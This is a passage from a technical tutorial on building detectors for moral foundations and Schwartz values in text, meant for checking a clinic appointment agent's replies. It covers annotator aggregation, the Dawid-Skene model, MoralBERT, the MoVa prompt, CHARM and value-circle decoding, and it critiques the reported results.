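Both rules treat all annotators as equally reliable. The Dawid-Skene model instead estimates how often each annotator makes each kind of mistake and weights their votes accordingly. It starts from Bayes' rule, by which the probability of a true label, given the annotators' votes, is proportional to two things multiplied together: how common that label is, and how likely those votes would be if it were true. If the annotators make their mistakes independently, the likelihood of the votes is the product of the likelihoods of each vote. For text i, this gives:

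P(zᵢ = k | votes) ∝ πₖ × ∏ⱼ θⱼ(yᵢⱼ | k)

Here zᵢ is the true label of text i, πₖ is the share of texts whose true label is k, and yᵢⱼ is the label that annotator j gave text i. θⱼ(yᵢⱼ | k) is the probability that annotator j gives that label when the true label is k. Dividing each result by the sum of the results for all possible labels turns it into a probability.

For the reply about the brother's shifts, one annotator said "yes" to fairness and two said "no". Suppose the prior, the share of replies that express fairness, is 0.2. Each annotator has a sensitivity (recall) of 0.47 and a false positive rate of 0.10.

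- **If fairness is present:** 0.2 × 0.47 × 0.53 × 0.53 = 0.0264
- **If fairness is absent:** 0.8 × 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.0648
- **Probability that it is present:** 0.0264 ÷ (0.0264 + 0.0648) = 0.29

The any-annotator rule would label the reply "yes" and the majority rule would label it "no". The model's estimate of 0.29 is higher than the prior of 0.2, even though two of the three votes were "no". This is because a "yes" from someone who rarely raises false alarms is stronger evidence than a "no" from someone who misses half of all true cases.

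| "Yes" votes out of three | Any-annotator | Majority | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | No | 0.05 |
| 1 | Yes | No | 0.29 |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | 0.76 |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | 0.96 |

Converting these probabilities into labels with a threshold of 0.5 gives the same result as the majority rule. The model differs from the majority rule when annotators vary in reliability or when the prior changes. If the person who said "yes" had a false positive rate of only 0.02, the probability would rise to 0.67. If half of all replies expressed fairness, the original three votes would give 0.62. A developer can also train a detector on the probabilities, so that its output reflects the uncertainty in the labels.

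Nobody knows annotators' error rates in advance. A common approach starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and estimates each annotator's error rates from it. It then uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much. Skorski and Landowska add a weak initial assumption that annotators are right more often than wrong, which keeps the estimates sensible for people who labelled few texts.

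The model therefore measures annotators' accuracy against a truth inferred from their labels. If nearly all of them overlook the same appeals to sanctity, their agreement will count as accuracy. The 52.7% miss rate has the same limitation. Skorski and Landowska asked an independent expert to review posts in which LLMs found much more moral content than people had, and the expert sided with the LLMs in most cases. This supports the view that people miss a lot, but because the review covered only those posts, it can't show how often people were right to see more than the LLMs did.

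The model also needs annotators to label many of the same texts. Ren and colleagues linked annotators who had labeled at least 500 of the same tweets and found several separate clusters. Without enough texts labeled by both clusters, it is hard to tell whether one cluster labels more cautiously than another or received tweets with less moral content.

### Learning each annotator's labels

Another approach drops the single true label and predicts how each annotator would label a text. Ren and colleagues did this with the Twitter corpus by adding an "annotator layer" to BERT. For each foundation, BERT reads a tweet and produces scores for virtue, vice and absent. The simpler version of the layer adjusts these scores with three numbers per annotator, one for how readily that person uses each label. For 23 annotators, this adds only 69 numbers to the model. The larger version gives each annotator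 a separate set of weights, so two people can respond differently to the same features of a text.

Ren and colleagues tested the models on tweets they had not seen in training. The table gives macro-F1 for predicting individual annotators' labels.

| Foundation | BERT alone | With annotator biases | With annotator weights | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.75 | +0.08 |
| Fairness | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.75 | +0.05 |
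| Loyalty | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.70 | +0.08 |
| Authority | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.71 | +0.14 |
| Purity | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.73 | +0.17 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.73 | +0.10 |

The gains show that much of the disagreement is predictable, but not that it comes from different moral views. The model performed about equally well when the researchers replaced the learned biases with counts of how often each annotator used each label. Two of the annotators had similar biases on care and opposite biases on fairness, so neither was simply more willing than the other to use moral labels.

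Some of the improvement may also come from what an annotator's identity reveals about a tweet's topic. Different clusters of annotators received different tweets, so knowing who labelled a tweet gives some information about its subject and how often such tweets are moral. Ren (2025), in *Quantifying Annotator Reliability in Moral Classification of Texts*, describes a network that could help separate the effects of annotators and topics, with a layer for each. The topic layer learns how common each moral value is within a topic. One version of the annotator layer learns a full table of each person's error rates, much like the Dawid-Skene model, but it trains together with BERT, so the wording of a text also helps determine its likely label.

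Annotator-specific models are awkward to use on agents because an overseer needs to know whether a new reply expresses a moral judgement, and none of the 23 annotators has seen that reply. Ren and colleagues tried averaging the predictions for all 23. The simple version matched ordinary BERT at predicting the aggregated labels, but the larger version did substantially worse, probably because it had to predict how people would label tweets unlike any they had seen. For now, the larger model is more useful for studying annotators than for checking agents.

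### When the distribution is the target

Researchers sometimes want to predict the spread of opinion itself. Russo and colleagues built the Moral Dilemma Dataset for this purpose. It is the same collection of Reddit dilemmas they used to compare people's values with LLMs', and it contains 51,776 individual judgements, about 32 per dilemma.

Russo and colleagues began with 22,451 posts from r/AmItheAsshole and the direct replies to them. They kept only the verdicts that the poster was or was not in the wrong, which made up 98.6% of comments. GPT-4o-mini then rewrote each post to remove the forum's style, so that models could not simply recall the original. The researchers discarded any rewrite that GPT-4o-mini still recognised as coming from the forum, which left 7.2% of the posts.

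Each model judged each dilemma as many times as people had, and its error was the difference between its share of "acceptable" verdicts and theirs. If 20 of 32 people call an action acceptable and a model does so every time, the model agrees with the majority but has an error of 1 − 0.625 = 0.375. The best single models had an average error of 0.25, and a mix of several models had 0.22. On the most divisive dilemmas, the errors rose to about 0.34 for GPT models and 0.30 for the mix. Sampling alone would produce an error of about 0.10 on an evenly split dilemma with 32 judgements from people and 32 from the model, so chance explains only part of these errors.

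The rewriting may explain some of the rest, because people judged the original posts and the models judged the rewrites. In a separate test, readers of the two versions gave matching answers to 86–92% of questions about the facts, but this doesn't show that they would have reached the same verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that a neutral retelling changed about a quarter of LLMs' verdicts, which suggests that style can affect verdicts even when the facts stay the same.

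The dataset also reflects only the people who chose to comment on one forum, so its distributions are more useful for identifying contested questions than as a standard for every agent to match. An agent that always gives the same confident verdict on a dilemma that divides people evenly hides a disagreement its user might want to know about.

### Error or moral difference

Whether to remove or preserve disagreement among annotators depends on its cause. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) distinguishes disagreement that better task design can reduce from disagreement that reflects annotators' identities and values. For the second kind, it recommends modelling the full range of labels, an approach called strong perspectivism. Many texts involve both kinds.

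There is good evidence that some disagreement is error. In *MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas et al., 2025), two people labeled the moral content of Portuguese tweets and then discussed their disagreements, which cleared up misunderstandings about the task and raised agreement. *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification* (Mokhberian, Hopp et al., 2022) looked for errors automatically. One of its measures flags a label as suspect if the text resembles texts with other labels more than texts with the same label. Removing suspect labels improved classification on three moral foundations datasets.

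But a filter like this can remove a consistent minority view. If most annotators label tweets about abortion as fairness and one labels them as sanctity, that annotator's labels will look like mistakes. A detector trained on the remaining labels may score better because the task has become easier, even if the filter removed a legitimate reading of the tweets.

Annotators can label text in predictable ways because of their moral views or because they misunderstood the labelling guide. Ren and colleagues treat the success of their annotator layer as a sign that disagreement contains meaningful perspectives, but misunderstandings could also explain it. Researchers would need to know more about the annotators to tell which explanation is right. Hoover and colleagues collected annotators' political views and answers to a moral foundations questionnaire, but Ren and colleagues did not have access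 to this information.

Demographic data may be a poor substitute for asking annotators about their values directly. *That is Unacceptable* gave annotators a moral foundations questionnaire and found no statistically significant link between their scores and their gender, age or role. A developer who recruits equal numbers of men and women, for instance, can't assume that the group covers a wide range of moral views.

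A more direct test would have annotators label some texts twice, with a discussion of the guide in between. Careless slips and misunderstandings of the guide should mostly disappear the second time. Differences that remain are more likely to reflect how people see the moral question. Developers who can't do this should at least keep each person's labels separately, because nobody can recover them from a majority vote.

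### Other languages and cultures

The three main collections are in English, and their annotators represent a narrow range of moral views. The Twitter annotators were students at one American university, and the news annotators all came from the United States. A detector trained on their labels may miss appeals to authority or sanctity that are obvious to readers elsewhere.

Trager and colleagues collected 3,000 tweets: 1,067 in Portuguese, 704 in English, 621 in Italian and 608 in Persian. Native speakers gave each moral tweet up to three labels from the ten virtues and vices, and highlighted the words that justified each label. Researchers can use these highlights to check whether a detector responds to the same words as a person.

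The Portuguese tweets had two annotators and the tweets in each other language had one, so agreement can be measured only for Portuguese. The Portuguese kappa scores were above 0.60 for every category, but the researchers calculated them after the annotators' discussion, so they overstate how well people would agree when working alone. When an LLM's labels for the Persian tweets differ from the reference labels, the LLM may be wrong, or another Persian speaker might have agreed with it.

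Comparisons between languages are also risky, because the tweets cover different subjects. All of them come from hate-speech datasets, but many of the Italian tweets are about politics or immigration, while the Portuguese ones date from the resignation of a justice minister in Jair Bolsonaro's government. Loyalty and betrayal are more prominent in the Portuguese tweets than in the others, but a minister's break with a president would probably prompt talk of loyalty in any language.

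Collecting texts in another language doesn't necessarily bring in another moral outlook. *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (2024) covers posts from the Chinese platform Weibo. Its training guide closely follows the Twitter corpus's guide, including the warning against "fabricating agreement" and the example of a conservative Christian's view of abortion. Annotators can use such a guide to find the five foundations in Chinese posts, but not to record a moral concern outside those five.

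## Building the moral detector

A developer can turn labels and annotated texts into a detector in several ways. A tweet from *MoralBERT* (Preniqi, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the results can differ: "Those who deceive young men by selling war as an adventure are cruel monsters." The table lists the tweet's labels from human annotators, a short moral dictionary, the fine-tuned encoder MoralBERT, and GPT-4, which Preniqi and colleagues prompted with a one-sentence description of each label.

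| Source | Labels |
|---|---|
| Human annotators | Harm, cheating, oppression |
| Dictionary | Care/harm, loyalty/betrayal |
| MoralBERT | Harm, cheating, betrayal |
| GPT-4 | Care, harm |

All four include harm. The dictionary and GPT-4 miss the deception, and each automatic method adds a label that the annotators did not choose.

### Dictionary counts

A moral dictionary has a list of words for each foundation. The program counts how many words of a text are on each list and divides each count by the length of the text. This gives one score per foundation, which the developer compares with a threshold.

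*MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists 88 words that three standard moral dictionaries share. "War" and "cruel" are on the care list, and "war" is also on the loyalty list. The tweet has 14 words, so it scores 2/14 for care and 1/14 for loyalty. It scores zero for fairness because "deceive" is not on the fairness list.

A longer dictionary could include "deceive", but it would still ignore how words combine. It would count both "He was never cruel" and "The supermarkets are in a price war" as matches for care. Dictionaries just as often miss moral content that is expressed without moral words. For example, "Your co-workers have been covering your brother's shifts for months" hints at unfairness.

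A word on a moral foundation's list can even be evidence against that foundation. Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on dictionary words to see which ones predicted human labels. For sanctity, "sacred" got a weight of +1.62, while "disease" got −0.47 even though all three dictionaries list it under sanctity. People who mention disease are often discussing medicine rather than sanctity.

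Dictionaries take almost no compute to run, and anyone can see which word caused a flag, but their accuracy is low. Preniqi and colleagues tested MoralStrength, a dictionary that also rates how strongly each word expresses a foundation, and found an average F1 of 0.26 across ten virtues and vices.

### Word-embedding axes

A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector. An algorithm learns these vectors from large amounts of text, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. A developer can use them to build an axis for each foundation:

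fairness axis = average vector of "fair", "honest", "just" − average vector of "unfair", "cheat", "fraud"

The program averages the vectors of all the words in a text and computes the cosine of the angle between that average and the axis. A cosine near 1 indicates fairness, and one near −1 indicates cheating. This method can handle words outside the dictionary. For example, "deceive" has a similar vector to "cheat", so it should pull the war tweet towards the cheating end.

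Averaging discards word order, so "The recruits deceived the officers" and "The officers deceived the recruits" get the same score. Adding "not" barely changes the average. Opposites such as "honest" and "dishonest" also appear in similar contexts, which makes the axis imprecise. Sentence embeddings, like the ones Park and colleagues trained, avoid the word-order problem by representing a whole sentence at once.

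Embeddings can also serve as input to a trained classifier. Preniqi and colleagues tried this with Word2Vec, an early embedding method, and got an average F1 of 0.16, lower than the dictionary's. They used the classifier's default settings, which don't compensate for rare labels, so the embeddings may not be the main reason for the low score.

### Frames and knowledge graphs

A frame describes a type of event and the roles in it. Deception, for example, has a deceiver, a victim and a false belief. A frame-based detector first runs a parser, which identifies the events in a sentence and who or what fills each role. For the war tweet, the parser should return a deception with "young men" as the victim. The detector then looks up deception in a knowledge graph, a network of linked concepts, and follows a hand-made link from deception to cheating.

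Preniqi and colleagues note that earlier researchers used knowledge graphs to classify moral content without training examples. Such a detector can show the whole path from word to label, and it can identify who deceived whom, which an average of word vectors can't. But experts have to build the graph's links, and parsers handle slang, sarcasm and incomplete sentences poorly.

Even with better parsing, a detector that links events to foundations will label both the tweet and "The report describes how recruiters deceive young men", which contains the same event but no judgement.

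### Fine-tuned encoders

An encoder reads the whole text and turns it into one vector, h, which has 768 numbers in the basic version of BERT. Each word's contribution depends on the words around it, so "cruel" can have a different effect in "cruel monsters" and "not cruel at all". For each label k, a final layer multiplies h by a set of weights, adds a constant, and converts the result into a probability:

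zₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ

pₖ = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₖ))

Every label has its own probability, so harm and cheating can both be likely. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the multi-label loss, where yₖ is 1 if the label is present and 0 if it is absent, and K is the number of labels:

loss = −(1/K) × Σₖ [yₖ log pₖ + (1 − yₖ) log(1 − pₖ)]

Cheating is present in the war tweet, so a predicted probability of 0.9 for cheating adds 0.11 to the sum, while 0.1 adds 2.30.

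Rare labels are hard to learn. If a label is present in 2% of texts, a model can keep its loss low by always giving that label a small probability. One remedy is to weight the errors. Preniqi and colleagues gave each class a weight of N/N_c, where N is the number of training texts and N_c is the number in that class. Only 715 of their roughly 36,000 texts have the label purity, so its presence has a weight of about 50 and its absence a weight of about 1. Missing a case of purity then adds about 50 times as much to the loss as a false alarm.

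Lowering the threshold has a similar effect and needs no retraining. In *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) trained an encoder to detect the 19 refined Schwartz values. Its macro-F1 on the test texts was 0.281 with the usual threshold of 0.5 and 0.311 with a threshold of 0.30, which they chose using separate validation texts.

MoralBERT uses a separate BERT model for each virtue and vice. Preniqi and colleagues also tried a single model for all the labels, but it performed much worse. The separate models need more computation, since checking a text for ten labels means running ten models of 110 million parameters each. Even together, the ten models are small by current standards, and an ordinary graphics card can run them.

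### MoralBERT's domain-adversarial training

Preniqi and colleagues trained MoralBERT on posts from Twitter, Reddit and Facebook. About 70% of the Reddit comments are non-moral, compared with only 24% of the Facebook posts, which all concern vaccination. A model could therefore lower its loss by recognising the platform and guessing from how common non-moral posts are there, but this shortcut would fail on an agent's conversations.

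Domain-adversarial training tries to remove information about the platform:

1. BERT turns the text into a vector e, and a trainable matrix W turns e into a new vector, h = We.
2. One classifier uses h to predict the moral label.
3. Another classifier uses h to predict the platform.
4. Training improves both classifiers. But the correction from the platform classifier changes sign before it reaches W and BERT, so they change in the direction that makes the platform harder to identify.
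5. Two penalties limit how far h can move from e, so that it keeps what BERT already represents about language.

In effect, W and BERT minimise the moral loss minus the platform loss, plus the penalties.

Adversarial training, which hides the platform from the model, raised the average F1 from 0.45 to 0.48 when the training and test posts came from the same three platforms. In a harder test, Preniqi and colleagues trained on Twitter and Reddit and tested on Facebook posts about vaccines. Ordinary MoralBERT scored 0.22 and the adversarial version 0.24, each with a standard deviation of about 0.03. The method may help a little, but it doesn't teach the model how people argue about vaccines, and it recovers almost none of the accuracy lost in moving to a new platform.

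Some of MoralBERT's errors come from its training labels. The Reddit corpus does not distinguish virtues from vices, so Preniqi and colleagues used a sentiment tool to separate them. That tool could easily label a sad comment that praises someone's kindness as harm. MoralBERT's output includes no reasons, so an overseer would have to read the text to tell such an error from a correct label.

### Natural-language inference

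Zero-shot methods need no annotated examples of the labels. One such method uses a natural-language inference model, which estimates the probability that one text (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). The text to label is the premise. The developer writes a hypothesis for each label, such as "The author condemns cheating," and uses the estimated probability as that label's score.

The war tweet implies that hypothesis, but "The report describes how recruiters deceive young men" does not. With the hypothesis "This text is about cheating", both would score highly, and the detector could not distinguish moral judgements from descriptions of moral subjects. The developer has to word each hypothesis carefully and test it. The model has to process the text once per hypothesis, so computation grows with the number of labels.

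### Prompted LLMs and MoVa

Chen and colleagues developed MoVa to find a prompt that works across many kinds of text and several moral theories. They compared two ways of asking an LLM which moral foundations a text expresses. With the one-at-a-time prompt, they name one foundation and ask for a 1 or a 0, so five foundations take five requests. With the all-at-once prompt, they list the five foundations as pairs, such as Care/Harm, and ask for a 1 or a 0 for each in a single answer.

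On the Reddit corpus, asking GPT-4o-mini about one moral foundation at a time gave an F1 of 0.17 for authority and 0.26 for sanctity. Asking about all the foundations in a single prompt gave 0.43 and 0.38.

Chen and colleagues suspected that the answer for one foundation helps the model judge the others. To test this, they again used a separate request for each foundation, but included the model's answers for the other four from the all-at-once request. For instance, the request about fairness included the answers for care, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

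| F1 on Reddit | One at a time | One at a time, with the other four answers |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Fairness | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Loyalty | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Authority | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Sanctity | 0.26 | 0.35 |

This is good evidence that the other labels help, but it is less clear why. The foundations appear together more often than chance would predict, which may help the model, but the correlations are only 0.12 to 0.24. Seeing the full list may also help by letting the model compare how well each foundation fits a text. The two original prompts also differ in wording, which could account for part of the gap between them.

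The result seems to contradict Preniqi and colleagues, who got better results from separate models. A likely explanation is that a small encoder has to learn every label from limited data, with limited capacity shared among them, while an LLM already has some knowledge of all five foundations from its training.

Adding definitions, examples or dictionary words to the all-at-once prompt did not significantly improve detection of moral foundations, and asking for reasons before the labels made it significantly worse. Definitions did seem to help with Morality-as-Cooperation, a less familiar scheme, where they gave the best F1 for four of seven labels.

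An LLM's answer of 1 or 0 leaves no threshold to adjust, so Chen and colleagues also recorded the probability of each answer. If the model gives "1" and "0" log-probabilities of −0.36 and −1.20, their probabilities are 0.70 and 0.30, and the label's score is 0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.30) = 0.70. Some companies don't give access to these probabilities. DeepSeek's interface, for example, returned unusable values, so Chen and colleagues could not adjust the threshold for that model.

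They also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on annotated tweets, Reddit comments and news, then tested it on other kinds of text, such as debate arguments and rules of thumb. Training on 50 or 300 examples often made it worse than the prompt alone, especially for loyalty and sanctity. Even after 30,000 examples, the prompt alone was the best method in 12 of 20 comparisons. But on text like the training data, fine-tuned encoders did better than the prompt.

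Prompting is cheap for short texts. Chen and colleagues list a cost of about $0.07 per 1,000 input tokens (word fragments), but this conflicts with their quoted GPT-4o-mini price of $0.15 per million tokens. The $0.07 figure fits the cost of labelling about 1,000 texts. At that rate, labelling a million turns of conversation would cost about $70, though a stronger model could cost many times more.

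The prompt introduces every text as "morality-related", which is false for most of what an agent writes. This could cause false alarms that the test corpora would hardly reveal, because they contain so much moral language. A developer should remove that phrase and test the prompt on routine conversations.

### CHARM

*Less Is Moral* (Fu and Rizoiu, 2026) combines several of these designs in a detector called CHARM. CHARM uses Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight LLM with 8 billion parameters, as its encoder. It outputs ten probabilities, one for each virtue and each vice.

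Fu and Rizoiu train the model in two stages. They first train it to predict the five foundations using LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices. For the first stage, they use 30% of the training texts from the Twitter, Reddit and news collections, plus MFTCXplain, the multilingual tweets that Trager and colleagues annotated. In the second stage, they freeze the encoder and train three components on MFTCXplain alone.

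The rationale component learns from the words that annotators highlighted to justify their labels. It estimates how likely a person is to highlight each token, and CHARM gives the tokens with higher estimates more weight when it combines all the tokens into a single vector. In the war tweet, "deceive" and "cruel monsters" should get most of the weight.

Another component draws on Morality-as-Cooperation, a theory that explains morality as solutions to seven problems of living together: family, group, reciprocity, heroism, deference, fairness and property. A dictionary scores the text on all seven, and CHARM learns how much each of its ten moral labels should depend on each score. Using a dictionary brings back some of the weaknesses of that method, such as misleading scores when a word is negated.

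CHARM's last component estimates the probability that the text is hate speech, computes γ and β from that probability, and uses them to adjust the text's vector: u′ = u × (1 + γ) + β. Hateful posts often contain moral condemnation, so this estimate can help separate vices from virtues.

The table gives F1 scores for CHARM, Mformer (a set of RoBERTa encoders trained on the full Twitter, Reddit and news data), and GPT-4o-mini with the MoVa prompt.

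| Test texts | Source in CHARM's training data? | CHARM | Mformer | MoVa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Yes | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Reddit | Yes | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| News | Yes | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| MFTCXplain | Yes | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Debate arguments | No | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Social norms | No | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Rules about chatbot replies | No | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
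| Psychology vignettes | No | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Brazilian Instagram comments | No | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.36 |

CHARM outperforms Mformer on every source except Twitter. It also does far better than the MoVa prompt on familiar sources, but on unfamiliar ones it does better on two and worse on three. Fine-tuning still helps mainly on texts that resemble the training data.

Fu and Rizoiu report ROC-AUC gains of up to 15.3% in their abstract and up to 29.5% in their introduction. The higher figure matches the comparison with Mformer on MFTCXplain, which favors CHARM because Mformer never trained on that dataset. The 30% subsample also makes CHARM seem to need fewer resources than it does, since its base model is much larger than Mformer's and it learns from extra annotations.

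Removing one component at a time gives a better idea of what each contributes. Across the four unfamiliar English datasets, the full system has an average F1 of 0.54, compared with 0.41 for the same encoder with none of the three components. Without the cooperation scores, the average drops to 0.45, while removing either of the other components lowers it only to about 0.52. The biggest drop, from 0.67 to 0.50, is on the vignettes, of which there are only 132.

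The rationale component improves explanation more than accuracy. Fu and Rizoiu found that deleting the words CHARM picked out lowered its predicted probabilities by 0.25 on average, while keeping only those words lowered them by just 0.02. An overseer who sees "deceive" highlighted can therefore be fairly confident that the word affected the label.

### Detecting 19 Schwartz values

Schwartz values are harder to detect because there are more labels and neighbouring ones are easy to confuse. The war tweet might express universalism if its author was concerned for people in general, or benevolence if they were thinking of young men they know.

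Several 2026 studies by Yeste and Rosso use the same 74,231 sentences from news articles and political manifestos, most of them machine-translated into English. About half the sentences express at least one value. Societal security is the most common, at 7.9% of test sentences, and humility is the rarest, at 0.2%. Annotators marked whether each value was attained or constrained, but the studies merge the two labels, so a detector trained on them can't distinguish a sentence about achieving security from one about losing it.

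In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) tested the effects of surrounding text, model size and written definitions of the values. The table combines these results with those from *Human Values in a Single Sentence*. All the models in the table are versions of the encoder DeBERTa.

| Change | Macro-F1 before | Macro-F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| **Single-sentence study** | | |
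| Lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.30 | 0.281 | 0.311 |
| Add a gate and moral word counts | 0.311 | 0.313 |
| Add the previous two sentences and their values | 0.311 | 0.318 |
| Add counts of psychological word categories | 0.311 | 0.320 |
| Average three models | 0.320 | 0.332 |
| **Context study** | | |
| Add text from the rest of the document | 0.260 | 0.285 |
| Then add two definitions or guidelines | 0.285 | 0.314 |
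| Use a larger encoder, with document text | 0.285 | 0.280 |

Lower thresholds, document text and definitions each added about 0.03, and most other changes added 0.01 or less. Before these changes, two encoders from the same family, given the same single sentences, scored 0.311 in one study and 0.260 in the other. Model versions and training settings can therefore matter more than most of the improvements in the table.

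### Context, size and definitions

Document text helped the encoders but not the LLMs, which weren't trained on the task. Giving the LLMs the full document instead of one sentence lowered macro-F1 from 0.215 to 0.171 for Qwen2.5 (72 billion parameters) and from 0.198 to 0.181 for Gemma 3 (12 billion). Mistral Large (123 billion) fell slightly, from 0.208 to 0.202. Larger models didn't reliably score higher. All three are well behind current models, so these scores may be a poor guide to what prompting can achieve today.

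Adding definitions improved every model. Yeste and Rosso wrote 58 short entries that define the values, give labelling advice or contrast neighbouring values, and a search program added the two most similar entries to each input. They then repeated the experiment with two random entries instead. With document text, the encoder scored 0.285 without entries, 0.311 with random ones and 0.314 with relevant ones. Random entries probably helped the encoder almost as much as relevant ones because it saw all the entries many times during training. With the document prompt, random entries barely raised Gemma's score, while relevant ones raised it by about 0.02. Choosing the right definitions therefore matters more when prompting a model than when training an encoder.

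Extra text also causes new errors. When document text changed the encoder's labels for a sentence, it made them fully correct in 25% of cases and made correct labels wrong in 18%. For added definitions, the figures were 23% and 20%. In one article, an entry on societal security helped the encoder label a minister's argument that living standards depend on immigration. The same entry led it to add the societal security label to another sentence, where annotators had marked only conformity to rules. In an agent's conversation, a user's worries about safety could similarly affect the labels on the agent's reply.

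### Why a hard gate loses rare values

Half the sentences express no value, so it seems sensible to filter them out before looking for specific values. In *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, a separate classifier estimates whether a sentence contains any value, which Yeste and Rosso call "moral presence". If the estimate is below a threshold, a hard gate sets the probabilities of all 19 values to zero.

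The best gate had an F1 of 0.74, only 0.07 higher than answering "yes" to every sentence would give. The best gated system reached a macro-F1 of 0.313, about the same as the plain encoder's 0.311 and below the 0.320 of an ungated encoder that also used psychological word counts.

A gate can remove false alarms, but it can't recover a value that the main detector misses. It can also discard correct labels. For each value:

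final recall = share of its sentences that pass the gate × detector's recall on those sentences

If half of all humility sentences pass the gate and the detector finds 40% of those, the final recall is 20%.

The gate will probably be worst on rare values because it learns mostly from common ones. Only 107 of the 23,064 training sentences with a value express humility. One example in the labelling guide, "We should be happy and satisfied with what we have", has no obvious moral vocabulary. The test set contains 31 humility sentences among 7,403 with any value, so a gate that blocked all 31 would lower its own recall by only 0.4 percentage points. But the F1 for humility would fall to zero, and macro-F1 gives humility the same weight as societal security.

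Lowering the gate's threshold reduces this damage but also lets through more sentences that the gate should remove. The best system used a gate threshold of 0.10.

*Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) tested gates based on broader groups of values, such as openness to change and conservation. The system looked for a specific value only if it had first detected the group. In seven of eight groups, the best gated system scored 0.004 to 0.018 below the best single model without a gate. In the eighth, self-transcendence, it scored 0.005 higher. Such small differences could be due to chance, but they give no reason to add a gate.

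In the same study, a presence gate appeared to help on validation texts, raising macro-F1 for one pair of groups from 0.58 to 0.77, but only when the researchers left out the sentences it rejected. On the full test set, the score was 0.58 with or without the gate.

According to the abstract, threshold tuning also raised the score for another pair of groups from 0.41 to 0.57. In the detailed results, tuning alone raised it only to 0.43, and the rest of the increase required additional input features. For openness and conservation, using a separate threshold for each label lowered the score from 0.42 to 0.38, probably because there were too few examples of openness to choose a reliable threshold for that label.

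### Decoding by the value circle

A softer way to use Schwartz's theory is to adjust the final set of labels. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, place the 19 values at equal distances around the circle. Their decoder compares possible sets of labels and picks the one with the highest total:

- **Evidence:** each label adds log(p/(1 − p)) − log(τ/(1 − τ)), where p is its probability and τ its threshold. This is positive if p is above τ.
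- **Neighbours:** each pair of values within two steps on the circle adds up to 0.1.
- **Opposites:** each pair at least eight steps apart subtracts 0.2.
- **Size:** each label after the first subtracts 0.02.

Suppose an encoder gives societal security a probability of 0.60 and self-direction of thought 0.32, and both have a threshold of 0.30. Thresholds alone would return both values. In the decoder, security adds 1.25 to the score and self-direction adds only 0.09. The decoder subtracts 0.22 for keeping both because they are opposites, so it drops self-direction. If self-direction had a probability of 0.40, it would add 0.44 and the decoder would keep it.

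The decoder produced sets of labels that fit the circle better, with no loss of F1. The stable F1 was expected, because Yeste and Rosso only considered settings that kept it nearly unchanged on the validation texts. The better fit is more informative, because it did not appear when they put the values in random order or based the distances on how often values occur together. Building the circle into the training loss helped little, and a random order worked just as well.

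This kind of consistency can be a drawback when checking an agent. A reply such as "A permanent job is safer, but you'd have less freedom" raises two opposed values, and an overseer may particularly want to see that conflict. The decoder is more likely to hide the conflict when the evidence for one value is weak.

### Choosing a design

The choice between prompting a language model and training an encoder depends first on whether the labels are likely to change. A prompt can include a new label immediately, but an encoder must be retrained on new annotations. The MoVa prompt was developed for five moral foundations, yet GPT-4o-mini used it to detect a proposed sixth, liberty, in psychology vignettes with an F1 of 0.97. Each vignette clearly illustrates one foundation, so real conversations will be harder.

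If the labels are stable, the choice of detector depends on how much annotated text the developer has and whether it resembles the agent's output. A few hundred examples are more useful for testing a prompt and setting its thresholds than for training. With several thousand from the agent's own conversations, a fine-tuned encoder is probably the better choice, because it takes little compute to run on every turn and private conversations can stay on the developer's computers.

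For Schwartz values, it is reasonable to start with an encoder that predicts all the values directly, with tuned thresholds, some surrounding text and written definitions. Averaging a few models is worthwhile if the budget allows. But no system in the context study exceeded an F1 of 0.18 for humility, self-direction of thought or interpersonal conformity. If an overseer doesn't need to distinguish all 19 values, broader labels will be more reliable.

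The choice of detector can depend on whether its labels need to be explained. Labels from dictionaries and frame methods can be traced exactly, but these methods make too many errors to judge individual replies. CHARM's highlighted words are a better compromise between explanation and accuracy. An LLM can write a fluent reason for any label, but that reason may not be what produced the label. Asking for reasons first also made MoVa's labels less accurate. If the developer has access to the model, detectors that read its internal activations are another option.

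The clinic's appointment agent has no annotated conversations yet, so the all-at-once prompt is the sensible first choice. The developer should drop the phrase "morality-related" and check the results on a few hundred real turns, most of them routine. Sending the LLM only the turns that contain a word from a moral dictionary would add another hard gate. It would save money, but it would discard a reply like "Other patients have been waiting since March."

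## Building the topic detector and keeping topic apart from morality

The clinic's developer also needs to know what the agent's conversations are about so that a supervisor can, for example, look up every exchange about the waiting list. The developer can write a list of topics and have software assign them to conversations, or have software group similar texts and then name the groups.

Topic labels also help check the moral detector. If people make moral judgements more often about some topics than others, a detector can score well by recognising the topic alone.

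### Starting from a list

A list of topics works well when the developer already knows which ones matter. For the clinic, it might contain appointments, the waiting list, opening hours, prescriptions, bills and "other". Software can assign these topics by matching keywords, using an encoder trained on annotated turns, or giving an LLM judge the list with a one-line definition of each topic.

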